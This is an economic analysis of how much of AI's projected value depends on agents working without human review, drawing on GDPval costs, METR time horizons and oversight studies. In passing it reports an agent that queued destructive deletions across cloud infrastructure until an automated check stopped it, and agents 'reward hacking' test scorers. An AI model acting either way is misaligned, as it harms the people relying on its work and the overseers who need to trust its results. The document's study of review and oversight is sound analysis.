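# How Much of AI's Projected Economic Value Depends on Unsupervised Operation

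## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

An AI agent is a software system that plans a job and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a company's accounting system. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from stagnation to explosive growth, as Shenk (2026) points out in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Part of the disagreement is over whether people must still check what agents do and, if so, how much of the forecast gain would remain.

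### One job done in three ways

Somebody preparing a company's monthly financial report has to pull balances from the ledger, match them against bank statements, explain what changed since last month and send the report to a lender who relies on it.

In *assistance*, a person does the task and uses AI for parts of it. The accountant builds the report and asks a chatbot for a formula or a first draft of the commentary. In *supervised delegation*, an agent does the whole task, and a person checks the result or can step in before it takes effect (here, before the report reaches the lender). In *unsupervised operation*, the agent prepares the report and sends it without a person checking it first.

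These modes describe how an organisation arranges the work, not how capable the software is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show this with a similar job, a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. The model, its tools and the request stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. An "operator" drives the work and calls on the agent for help. A "collaborator" splits the work with it. A "consultant" comments on plans and drafts. An "approver" hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An "observer" can read the logs and switch the agent off.

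"Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves every step, checks every finished result, checks a sample, or answers only when the agent asks. In the first two cases, a person reviews the work before it takes effect. If an accountant reads only a sample, say one report in ten, the other nine go out unsupervised. An agent that asks for help when unsure is also unsupervised whenever it doesn't ask and nobody is watching.

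Many real systems combine supervised and unsupervised operation. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 750 clinical audits, questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Their oversight rule accepted some finished audits automatically and sent the rest to a clinician. One agent was right 72.8% of the time on its own and needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach a 76% accuracy target. Another was right 72.5% of the time and needed review of 29.6% to reach the same target. The other 60.8% and 70.4% of audits would take effect unsupervised, a difference that could not be predicted from the agents' nearly equal accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues also remark that organisations rarely need an agent to work unattended.

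Current practice relies heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% run at most ten steps before someone intervenes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, sampled about a million actions by agents built on the company's models and estimates that 73% had some human in the loop. A model made this classification from each action in isolation, so the figure misses any review that happens later.

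The definitions apply to whole tasks rather than individual steps. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing step-by-step approval in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automated check that blocks risky commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that agents at the robotics firm Nuro now run overnight under this "auto mode" and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. This is still supervised delegation because engineers review the result, even though nobody approves each step.

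### The autonomy-dependent share

The autonomy-dependent share is the fraction of AI's economic gain that disappears if a person must supervise the work:

**share = 1 − (gain with supervision ÷ gain without supervision)**

Both gains are measured against a world without AI. Measuring from today's economy would leave out the gains that supervised AI has already delivered, which would make the share that depends on unsupervised operation look larger.

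The following numbers are an illustration. They leave out the price of computing and the time it takes to set the task.

| Mode | Person's hours per report | Hours saved | Reports per 10 hours of a person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Assistance | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Supervised delegation | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Unsupervised operation | 0 | 10 | 50, if the computing budget stops there |

Supervised delegation, which includes a human check, saves 8 hours of labour and unsupervised operation saves 10, so the share of the saving that depends on unsupervised operation is 1 − 8/10, or 20%.

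A government that required human review would give up little income for whatever safety it gained if supervised designs keep most of the gain across the economy. If they keep only a small part, the requirement would sacrifice much more income and firms will resist it, as one would expect if Gwern is right, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents outcompete AI used purely as a tool.

Such estimates also depend heavily on the *supervisory span*, the number of hours of human-equivalent work completed per hour that people spend checking and repairing it. In the illustration, a 10-hour report takes 2 hours of checking and repair, so the span is 5. If the measure is labour saved and we ignore errors, the share is one divided by the span, or 20% at a span of 5 and 5% at a span of 20.

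### What removing the person adds

Removing the person can add value in four ways: no one spends time on review, agents don't wait for people, many agents can run at once, and growth no longer depends on the number of people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they operate on their own.

Review time is the easiest to see. *Marginal cost* is the cost of producing one more unit, here one more report. Under supervised delegation, it includes two hours of an accountant's pay (the *review cost*). Without the accountant, it falls to the price of the computing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory on this difference, in which computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, while limited human time constrains how far the cost of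 verifying the result can fall. If that is right, review will become a growing share of the cost of each supervised task, even if the hours of review never rise.

Human review also adds waiting time. A report that an agent finishes at midnight sits until the accountant arrives. Step-by-step approval is worse because the agent stops many times. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that the user can't start a large task and walk away. Among business customers, programmers on auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes, by Anthropic's count. The comparison was not an experiment, so the programmers who switched may have been more productive to begin with.

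Supervision also limits how many agents can run. An accountant can closely follow one agent but not hundreds, so attention becomes the scarce input, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the same limit in programming teams, where reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Without a reviewer, the number of agents depends on the computing budget and the amount of useful work.

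Over decades this limit could affect the whole economy. In standard growth models, long-run growth depends on new ideas, which come from researchers, whose number depends on the population. AI that always needs a person holds growth down to the pace of population only if the supervisory span stops rising. While the span keeps rising, each person can oversee ever more research, and output can grow much faster than the population. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs also distinguish AI by its need for people. According to IESE Insight's summary of their work, *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs*, non-autonomous AI cannot produce knowledge work without human help, while autonomous AI needs very little. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, uses a similar distinction in its two scenarios, one with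 strictly assistive AI and one with fully autonomous AI.

### What removing the person can destroy

A person who checks work catches some errors that would otherwise go undetected and affect later work. In 2025 the research group Penrose Labs had AI models keep a software company's books using a year of real data. The Australian outlet ifa reports that the balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month but later drifted more than 15% away. Those models are old now, so the size of the error is weak evidence about current agents. But each month's closing balance is still the next month's opening balance, so a mistake that a reviewer would have fixed in January is still there in December if no one checks the books.

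Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, supply the arithmetic. Suppose a worker does the job correctly with probability *p*<sub>w</sub> and the AI with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>, and a check catches an AI error with probability *φ*. A worker who finds an error redoes the job. Then:

- unsupervised operation succeeds with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>;
- supervised delegation succeeds with probability *p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × *φ* × *p*<sub>w</sub>.

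Their numerical example sets *p*<sub>w</sub> at 0.75 and *p*<sub>a</sub> at 0.65, so delegating the job without a check lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. As an illustration with those values, a check that catches half of the errors raises the success rate to 78%, above the worker's 75%. The check has to catch about 38% of errors for delegation to match manual work.

It is unclear whether real reviewers catch that much. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear people down until review becomes a reflex. Removing such a reviewer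 loses very little. However, Anthropic sells the product, and its test covered single commands in the middle of a session, which is quite different from an accountant reading a finished report. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reasonably argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can see independently what the agent is doing.

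Rare large losses are harder to measure. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of cloud software and had queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it. The *failure loss* is the harm from a wrong result that takes effect unnoticed, not counting the work of repairing it, and a few such cases can outweigh many small savings. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one report in a thousand contains an error whose failure loss equals 5,000 hours of work. That averages 5 hours per report, which reduces the gain from unsupervised operation from 10 hours to 5. A trial of 100 reports would contain no such error about nine times out of ten.

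If the accountant would have caught that error, supervised delegation still gains 8 hours, and the share becomes 1 − 8/5, or −60%. A negative share means supervision adds value. A firm that bears its own losses would then keep the accountant, so the share should not fall below zero where firms choose task by task. This may not hold for the economy as a whole. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms that deploy unverified agents keep the savings while others bear part of the risk, so skipping the check can be profitable for a firm even when it causes a net loss to society.

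### Why the share has no single value

The share of value that depends on unsupervised operation varies with the alternative it is compared against. The share in the table was 20% compared with supervised delegation, but it rises to 50% compared with assistance, which saves only 5 hours. An estimate that compares full autonomy with purely assistive AI therefore attributes to autonomy some of the gain from handing over the whole task, which a firm can get while keeping its reviewer.

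The choice of measure can change the result even more. The last column of the table counts output per person instead of labour saved. In 10 hours of a person's time, supervised delegation produces 4 more reports than work without AI, and unsupervised operation produces 49 more. The share of the gain that depends on unsupervised operation rises to 1 − 4/49, or 92%, even though the agent and the accountant are the same. Which figure is right depends on whether the extra reports are useful. A company needs only one set of monthly accounts, so labour saved at fixed output is the better measure there. For work where more output stays valuable, perhaps software or drug research, output per person is better.

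National statistics can misstate the value that AI adds. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists treat its growth as the best available proxy for technological progress, as Sytsma (2025) explains in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*. A firm that buys more servers and runs agents on them can raise output per hour without raising TFP, so a TFP estimate may leave out much of the value of running many agents. GDP can overstate the value of work with unnoticed errors, because it records a faulty report at the price the client paid.

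The date matters because both gains change over time. Better agents need less repair, which raises the gain from supervised delegation, and they make fewer unnoticed errors, which raises the gain from unsupervised operation. How people use agents also changes. The longest stretches that Claude Code works without stopping nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that capability alone does not explain it. Reorganising work takes even longer. Factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but Sytsma notes that US productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants around them. An early estimate of what autonomy adds could likewise be too low if it is made before firms have reorganised.

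The choice of date matters most when unsupervised operation affects growth. Suppose supervised AI permanently raises output 20% above its level in a world without AI, and unsupervised AI does the same but then raises output by a further 1% every year. The autonomy-dependent share is 39% after ten years and 79% after fifty.

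## Costing one delegated task with and without human review

The accounting example used invented hours, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates from real work. GDPval is a test by the AI company OpenAI that compares AI models with professionals on office tasks. It records how long an expert takes to do each task and how long an expert takes to judge a model's attempt. With those two times and a success rate, we can calculate the cost of a delegated task with and without human review.

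### What GDPval measured

The full *GDPval* test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, accountants and film editors. People with at least four years of experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. In one task, shown on the *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated manual for handling reservations.

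The cost figures come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. For each task, graders from that occupation saw the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The *win rate* is how often they ranked the model's work above the human expert's.

An expert takes 404 minutes (nearly seven hours) on average to do one of these tasks, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Judging a model's attempt takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The experts estimated their own times, which other members of the occupation checked and corrected, while software timed the graders.

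### The cost of trying the model first

Someone who hands a task to a model has to read the result, and has to do the job after all if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues write the expected time for "try once, then fix it" as

**T<sub>1</sub> = M + R + (1 − w) × H**

- *T*<sub>1</sub> is the expected time per task when the person gives the model one try;
- *M* is the time the model takes to produce its work;
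- *R* is the time a person takes to review it (109 minutes);
- *w* is the win rate, which stands in for the chance that the reviewer accepts the work;
- *H* is the time the expert takes to do the task alone (404 minutes).

Dividing *H* by *T*<sub>1</sub> gives the speed-up. Putting dollars in place of minutes gives the saving in cost.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a win rate of 39%. It produced its work in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the expert. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, most of it spent redoing rejected work. This is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone.

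The person can also reject the first attempt and ask for another, up to *n* times, before giving up and doing the job by hand:

**T<sub>n</sub> = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)<sup>n</sup>] ÷ w + (1 − w)<sup>n</sup> × H**

Here (1 − *w*)<sup>n</sup> is the chance that all *n* attempts fail, and [1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>n</sup>] ÷ *w* is the number of attempts the person should expect to review. With unlimited attempts, the last term disappears and the time becomes (*M* + *R*) ÷ *w*, which is 291 minutes for GPT-5.

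| GPT-5, 2025 results | Speed compared with the expert | Cost compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 times faster | 474 times cheaper |
| Try once, then fix it | 1.12 times faster | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Repeated tries | 1.39 times faster | 1.63 times cheaper |

The first row is not adjusted for quality, so it counts the 61% of GPT-5's work that did not win as if it were as good as the expert's.

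When an expert has to review the output, a weak model slows the work down, however fast the model is. Without review, GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the expert, but it won only 12.5% of comparisons. With review, trying it once slowed the expert to 0.87 times normal speed, and trying it repeatedly slowed the expert to 0.46 times. Trying the model saves time only if *M* + *R* is less than *w* × *H*, which with these figures requires a win rate above about 28%. The o4-mini model won 29.1% and made the expert 2% faster.

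### The same calculation with newer scores

Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the model's main version scored 70.9% on GDPval, counting ties with the expert as successes. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

The results depend heavily on whether a tie counts as a success. Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as work rated better than the expert's, so a tie is a failure and the person redoes a job that was already as good as their own. But the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is closer to the 38.8% that OpenAI later reported for wins and ties combined than to the 35.5% for clear wins, so they may have counted ties as successes. The table below shows the formulas' results both ways.

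The results are illustrative and assume that the expert and the reviewer take as long as they did in 2025. They count only the person's minutes, because a person can do other work while the model runs, so the GPT-5 figures differ slightly from the published ones. Each gain compares output per hour of human time with that of an expert working alone.

| Model | Wins or ties | Gain, one try | Gain, repeated tries | Clear wins | Gain, one try | Gain, repeated tries |
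|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.13 | 1.44 | 35.5% | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 1.78 | 2.63 | 49.8% | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.27 | 3.08 | 70.8% | 1.78 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.38 | 3.15 | not given | | |
| A perfect model | 100% | 3.71 | 3.71 | 100% | 3.71 | 3.71 |

The 70.8% figure for GPT-5.4's clear wins comes from a chart caption in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. The caption also gives an impossible number for ties, so the figure for wins may be wrong too.

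GPT-5 saved barely enough expert time to cover the review of its work. Eight months later, GPT-5.5 more than doubled what an expert produces in an hour. With GPT-5, a person would spend 356 minutes per task, 31% of it on review. With GPT-5.5, the total falls to 170 minutes and the share spent on review rises to 64%, because there is much less work to redo.

Current models are probably better still, but their scores can't be used in the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published when the model launched in July, reported only an Elo rating, which ranks competitors by their results against each other. The rating comes from a version of the test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, a gap at which the better competitor wins about 81% of the time on the usual Elo scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the company's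 later ranking, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. No human expert takes part in these comparisons, so a model's rank doesn't show how often it would beat a person.

### A perfect model that someone still checks

The upper limit assumes that the model's work is always acceptable but that a person must still read it before it takes effect. Human time per task then falls from 404 minutes to 109, a drop of 73%. Without the review, it falls to zero. So 27% of the labour saving (1 − 295/404) depends on removing the review. In money, the share is about 24%, since review costs $86 out of $361.

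The same 109 minutes of review also limit output. In the 404 minutes it takes to do one task by hand, a reviewer can approve at most 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7, tasks. This is the supervisory span for a perfect model, and only faster review, not a faster or cheaper model, can raise it.

With an imperfect model the share is larger. Counting only labour, and not the cost of errors, gives a share of 88% for GPT-5 (one try, ties accepted) and 42% for GPT-5.5. The share falls as models improve because people spend less time redoing rejected work. The 88% figure is misleading, though, because it counts the unsupervised model as saving hours even on work that the reviewer would have rejected.

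### Fixed demand and growing demand

The 27% loss and the ceiling of 3.7 describe the same perfect model and the same reviewer, although the loss sounds tolerable and the ceiling sounds severe. As an illustration, consider one copy of the model working at GPT-5's speed alongside one person for 404 minutes, the time the expert would need to do one task alone. They finish 3.7 tasks if the person checks everything, and the model finishes 90 if nobody checks. Subtracting the one task the expert would have done anyway leaves a gain of 2.7 tasks with review and 89 without it, so the share of the gain that depends on unsupervised operation is 1 − 2.7/89, or 97%.

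As with the monthly accounts, 27% is the right figure where demand for the work is fixed, as it is for the golf club, which needs only one reservations manual. The figure is closer to 97% where people would buy far more of the work if it were cheaper.

Most work lies somewhere between these cases, depending on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. This illustration assumes that the elasticity is constant, that the model is perfect, and that competition brings the price of a task down to its cost. At GPT-5's computing cost, a task costs $86.76 with review and $0.76 without. Buyers then gain the saving on the tasks they already bought, plus the value of the extra tasks minus the price of those tasks. The table shows that gain for each task they buy today.

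| Elasticity | Gain with review | Gain without review | Autonomy-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed demand) | $274 | $360 | 24% |
| 0.5 | $368 | $689 | 47% |
| 1 | $515 | $2,224 | 77% |
| 2 | $1,141 | about $171,000 | 99% |

The last row should not be taken literally, because it assumes that demand keeps growing at the same rate while the price falls to 1/474 of its former level. Demand for almost any kind of document would stop growing long before that. But the share reaches about half even when demand responds fairly weakly to price. Anyone who claims that human review would reduce the economic gain by only a quarter implicitly assumes that demand for the work hardly grows.

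Elasticity also determines whether there are enough reviewers. At an elasticity of 1, buyers want about four times as many tasks once the reviewed price has fallen by three quarters, and checking them takes slightly more hours than experts now spend doing the work. At higher elasticities, the occupation needs more qualified people than it has. Their pay would rise, which would raise the price of a reviewed task and push the share above the figure in the table.

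### When a check is worth its price

All of this treats the check as pure cost, since a perfect model makes no errors to catch. With an imperfect model, review pays for itself when

**q × d × L > C**

where *q* is the probability that the work contains a serious error, *d* the probability that the reviewer detects it, *L* the failure loss and *C* the review cost. The cost of repair drops out, on the assumption that the firm has to put the error right sooner or later, whoever finds it. Dividing *C* by *q* × *d* gives the break-even loss, above which the check is worth having.

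Take GDPval's $86 for the review and suppose, as an illustration, that the reviewer detects 80% of errors:

| Reliability of the model | Break-even failure loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1,075 |
| 99% | $10,750 |
| 99.9% | $107,500 |

Human review is worth paying for if an error would cost at least about three times the task's price at 90% reliability, or about thirty times at 99%. An error in the concierge's manual would rarely cost thirty times the price, but one in a financial report that a lender relies on easily could. A firm can apply this rule to each task separately and review only those where an error would be expensive enough.

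A win rate is a poor guide to *q*, because work can lose to an expert's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. The largest group was acceptable but weaker than the expert's version. About 29% was unfit for use, including roughly 3% that the raters called catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The raters thought another 23% was better than the expert's version.

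GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of the time, so around 18% of all its work was unfit for use and just under 2% was catastrophic. A review that looked only for catastrophes and caught 80% of them would pay for itself once the average catastrophe cost more than about $5,900. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losses is catastrophic, which is a guess, the threshold rises to about $24,000.

These ratings also suggest that the 2025 speed-up estimates were too low for many offices. A manager who accepted anything fit for use would have redone 18% of GPT-5's work instead of 61%. Trying GPT-5 once per task would then have multiplied output per human hour by 2.2, compared with 1.1 in the calculation based on win rates.

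The 80% detection rate is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much worse. GDPval's graders agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only 71% of the time, though this is weak evidence about detection because two people can see the same error and disagree about how much it matters. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Code, paid testers caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. At that detection rate, the break-even loss at 99% reliability would be about $63,000, and the $86 spent on review would be wasted for most office work.

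The decision to review also depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. A firm that pays for only half of the damage will compare its $86 with half of *L*, so at 99% reliability it will skip review until the total loss reaches $21,500. When the loss is between $10,750 and $21,500, unsupervised operation is profitable for the firm but harmful overall.

Errors reduce the autonomy-dependent share even when unsupervised operation still gains more than operation with review. For the 99% reliable model with a failure loss of $5,000, ignoring the small cost of repairs, unsupervised operation saves about $360 per task and loses an average of $50 to errors, for a gain of $310. Review costs $86 and reduces the average error loss to $10, for a gain of $264. The share is therefore 15%, compared with 24% when errors cost nothing. It reaches zero at a failure loss of $10,750.

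### How much the result depends on GDPval's figures

The 109 minutes is the least reliable number in the calculation because it comes from grading rather than from a review before delivery. The graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its files, compare at least two pieces of work and write a detailed justification. A manager who had set the task and received one document would probably finish sooner. But the graders could spot omissions more easily by comparing the model's work with the human expert's, which a real reviewer couldn't do. The graders also didn't have to trace each figure to its source or sign anything. If a real check takes half as long, the ceiling doubles to 7.4 and the share of the labour saving falls to 13%. If it takes twice as long, the ceiling is 1.9 and the share is 54%.

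The expert's time is also uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes in the cost analysis, but their summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With the longer time, the ceiling would be 5.2 and the share 19%. The costs are also biased low, because the $361 is based on the median worker's wage, and the experts were more experienced and would have cost more.

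GDPval also leaves out the work of explaining the job. Its requests already state what the expert wants and where to find the material, which somebody in an office would have to write down. When GDPval cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a proper brief takes 30 minutes. The labour share rises only from 27% to 29%, because both kinds of delegation need the brief. But unsupervised output is now limited too, because one person can brief only about 13 tasks in 404 minutes. The share of the extra output that depends on removing the check therefore falls from 97% to 85%.

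Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the model because people also review their own work or have a supervisor review it, and the 404 minutes don't include that time. If a human expert's work needed the same 109-minute check, the job would take 513 minutes without AI. A perfect model with review would then save 79% of the human time instead of 73%, and the share that depends on dropping the review would be 21%. Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that the expert's version is always good enough to use, which favors the expert.

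Repeated tries are harder to judge. The authors think their formula penalises the model here, because a person who rejects one attempt will improve the instructions for the next and review it faster. But the formula also assumes that every task has the same chance of success, which favours the model. If a model always succeeds at 70% of tasks and never at the other 30%, the formula gives an average of 156 minutes of review per task with unlimited tries, but the person would keep rejecting attempts at the hard tasks forever. Someone who knew which tasks were hard would do those by hand and average 198 minutes per task.

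Even the simpler formula for one try understates the cost of supervised delegation, because it multiplies the average failure rate by the average time. GDPval's win rates were highest for tasks that take an expert under two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer, so the tasks that take longest to redo are also the most likely to fail.

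## How task length affects whether an agent can be left alone

GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer, so a firm can't use one overall success rate to decide which jobs an agent could do without a check. The usual measure of this effect is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in March 2025.

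### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, goes as follows.

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to just under 30 hours.
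2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits times differing by multiples. Where no usable timing exists, an expert supplies the figure.
3. An agent attempts each task several times. People then look through suspicious passes for "reward hacks", in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the job.
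4. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures: **success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)**. Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are chosen to fit the results as closely as possible.
5. The curve passes through 50% where *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. A small *β* means that success falls off slowly with length, which puts the two horizons far apart.

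METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. A task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task.

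### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

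*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's revised test, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, citing the news site The Information. If that is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, it comes to about 40 hours. The length of task leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

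That pace, a doubling every 3.6 months or about 110 days, is faster than the 196 days METR estimated in January for 2019 onwards and the 131 days it estimated for 2023 onwards, but slower than its estimate of 89 days for 2024 onwards. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the leading horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

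### Why the 50% horizon is the wrong number for unsupervised work

An agent with a 40-hour horizon fails half of its 40-hour tasks. It can still be worth using if someone reviews its work, because at GDPval's review times, having the agent try a task first saves human time whenever its success rate is above 27%. If nobody reviews the work, half of the results that take effect are wrong.

How long a task could the same agent do at a success rate high enough to leave it alone? The simplest answer comes from a model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025. Suppose that in every hour of (human-equivalent) work the agent has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. Success then decays with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

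**success rate = 0.5<sup>t ÷ h</sup>**

Solving for task length gives a horizon of *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ *p*) at success rate *p*. With a half-life *h* of 40 hours, the horizon is 12.9 hours at 80%, 6.1 hours at 90%, 35 minutes at 99% and about three and a half minutes at 99.9%. On tasks of about 75 hours, the success rate is 27%. So this agent would be worth using under supervision on tasks of nearly two working weeks, but a firm that needs 99% reliability could leave it alone only on tasks of up to about half an hour.

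If the half-life doubles every 3.6 months, so does every other horizon. The 99% horizon has to grow 69-fold to reach 40 hours. That is 6.1 doublings, which would take about 22 months, until September 2028. At the doubling times METR estimated in January, it would take between 18 months (at the pace since 2024) and 39 months (at the pace since 2019).

The reliability a firm needs depends on what an error costs. The next table illustrates this by combining the break-even failure losses calculated from GDPval's review cost with the half-life model, for an average GDPval task of 404 minutes. It generously assumes that an agent's horizon is as long on office work as on METR's software tasks.

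| Failure loss | Reliability needed to drop the check | 50% horizon needed | Months after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,075 | 90% | 44 hours | less than 1 |
| $10,750 | 99% | 464 hours | 13 |
| $107,500 | 99.9% | 4,665 hours | 25 |

Each tenfold rise in the loss from a failure adds about a year to the wait before agents can do the work unchecked. On these assumptions, agents are already close to doing a day's office work unchecked when mistakes cost little, and are about two years from doing so when a mistake costs as much as a house deposit.

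### Where the half-life model fails

The model predicts that any agent's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR's measurements give larger ratios, including 5.5 for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, a research note that METR published in March 2026 gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10.

Opus 4.6's ratio is probably too high, because it depends on a few failures at very easy tasks. METR's note also estimates the ratio by giving all agents the same *β*, which predicted unseen tasks better than the standard method, and correcting for noise in the human times. With these changes, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is 5.2. The note's other corrected estimates range from about 4.4 to 6, all above 3.1.

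The table below illustrates the three ratios for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The last two columns use METR's curve, and the doubling time is 3.6 months throughout.

| | Half-life model | Ratio as for GPT-5 | Ratio as for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 3.1 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| 80% horizon | 12.9 hours | 7.3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% horizon | 6.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 1 hour |
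| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| Months until the 99% horizon is 40 hours | 22 | 29 | 40 |

So the half-life model is too optimistic about reliable work, and 22 months is closer to the early end of the range than to the middle. I would put most weight on the middle column, though nobody has measured anything near 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks would dominate the result. But it expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

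The likely reason for the misfit is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find the same pattern across 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and their chance of success depended only on the task's length. A mix of easy and hard tasks produces the curve seen in METR's data, where the success rate drops quickly at first, because the agent fails the hard tasks even when they are short, and then levels off as tasks get longer.

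An average success rate of 50% can include a group of jobs that the agent nearly always gets right, and a firm that does the same job every month can test whether its job is one of them. But confirming this takes many trials. Even after six successes in six attempts, the true failure rate could be more than a third. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 99% reliable takes 299 attempts without a failure, which is feasible for matching invoices but not for a 40-hour job that comes up twice a year.

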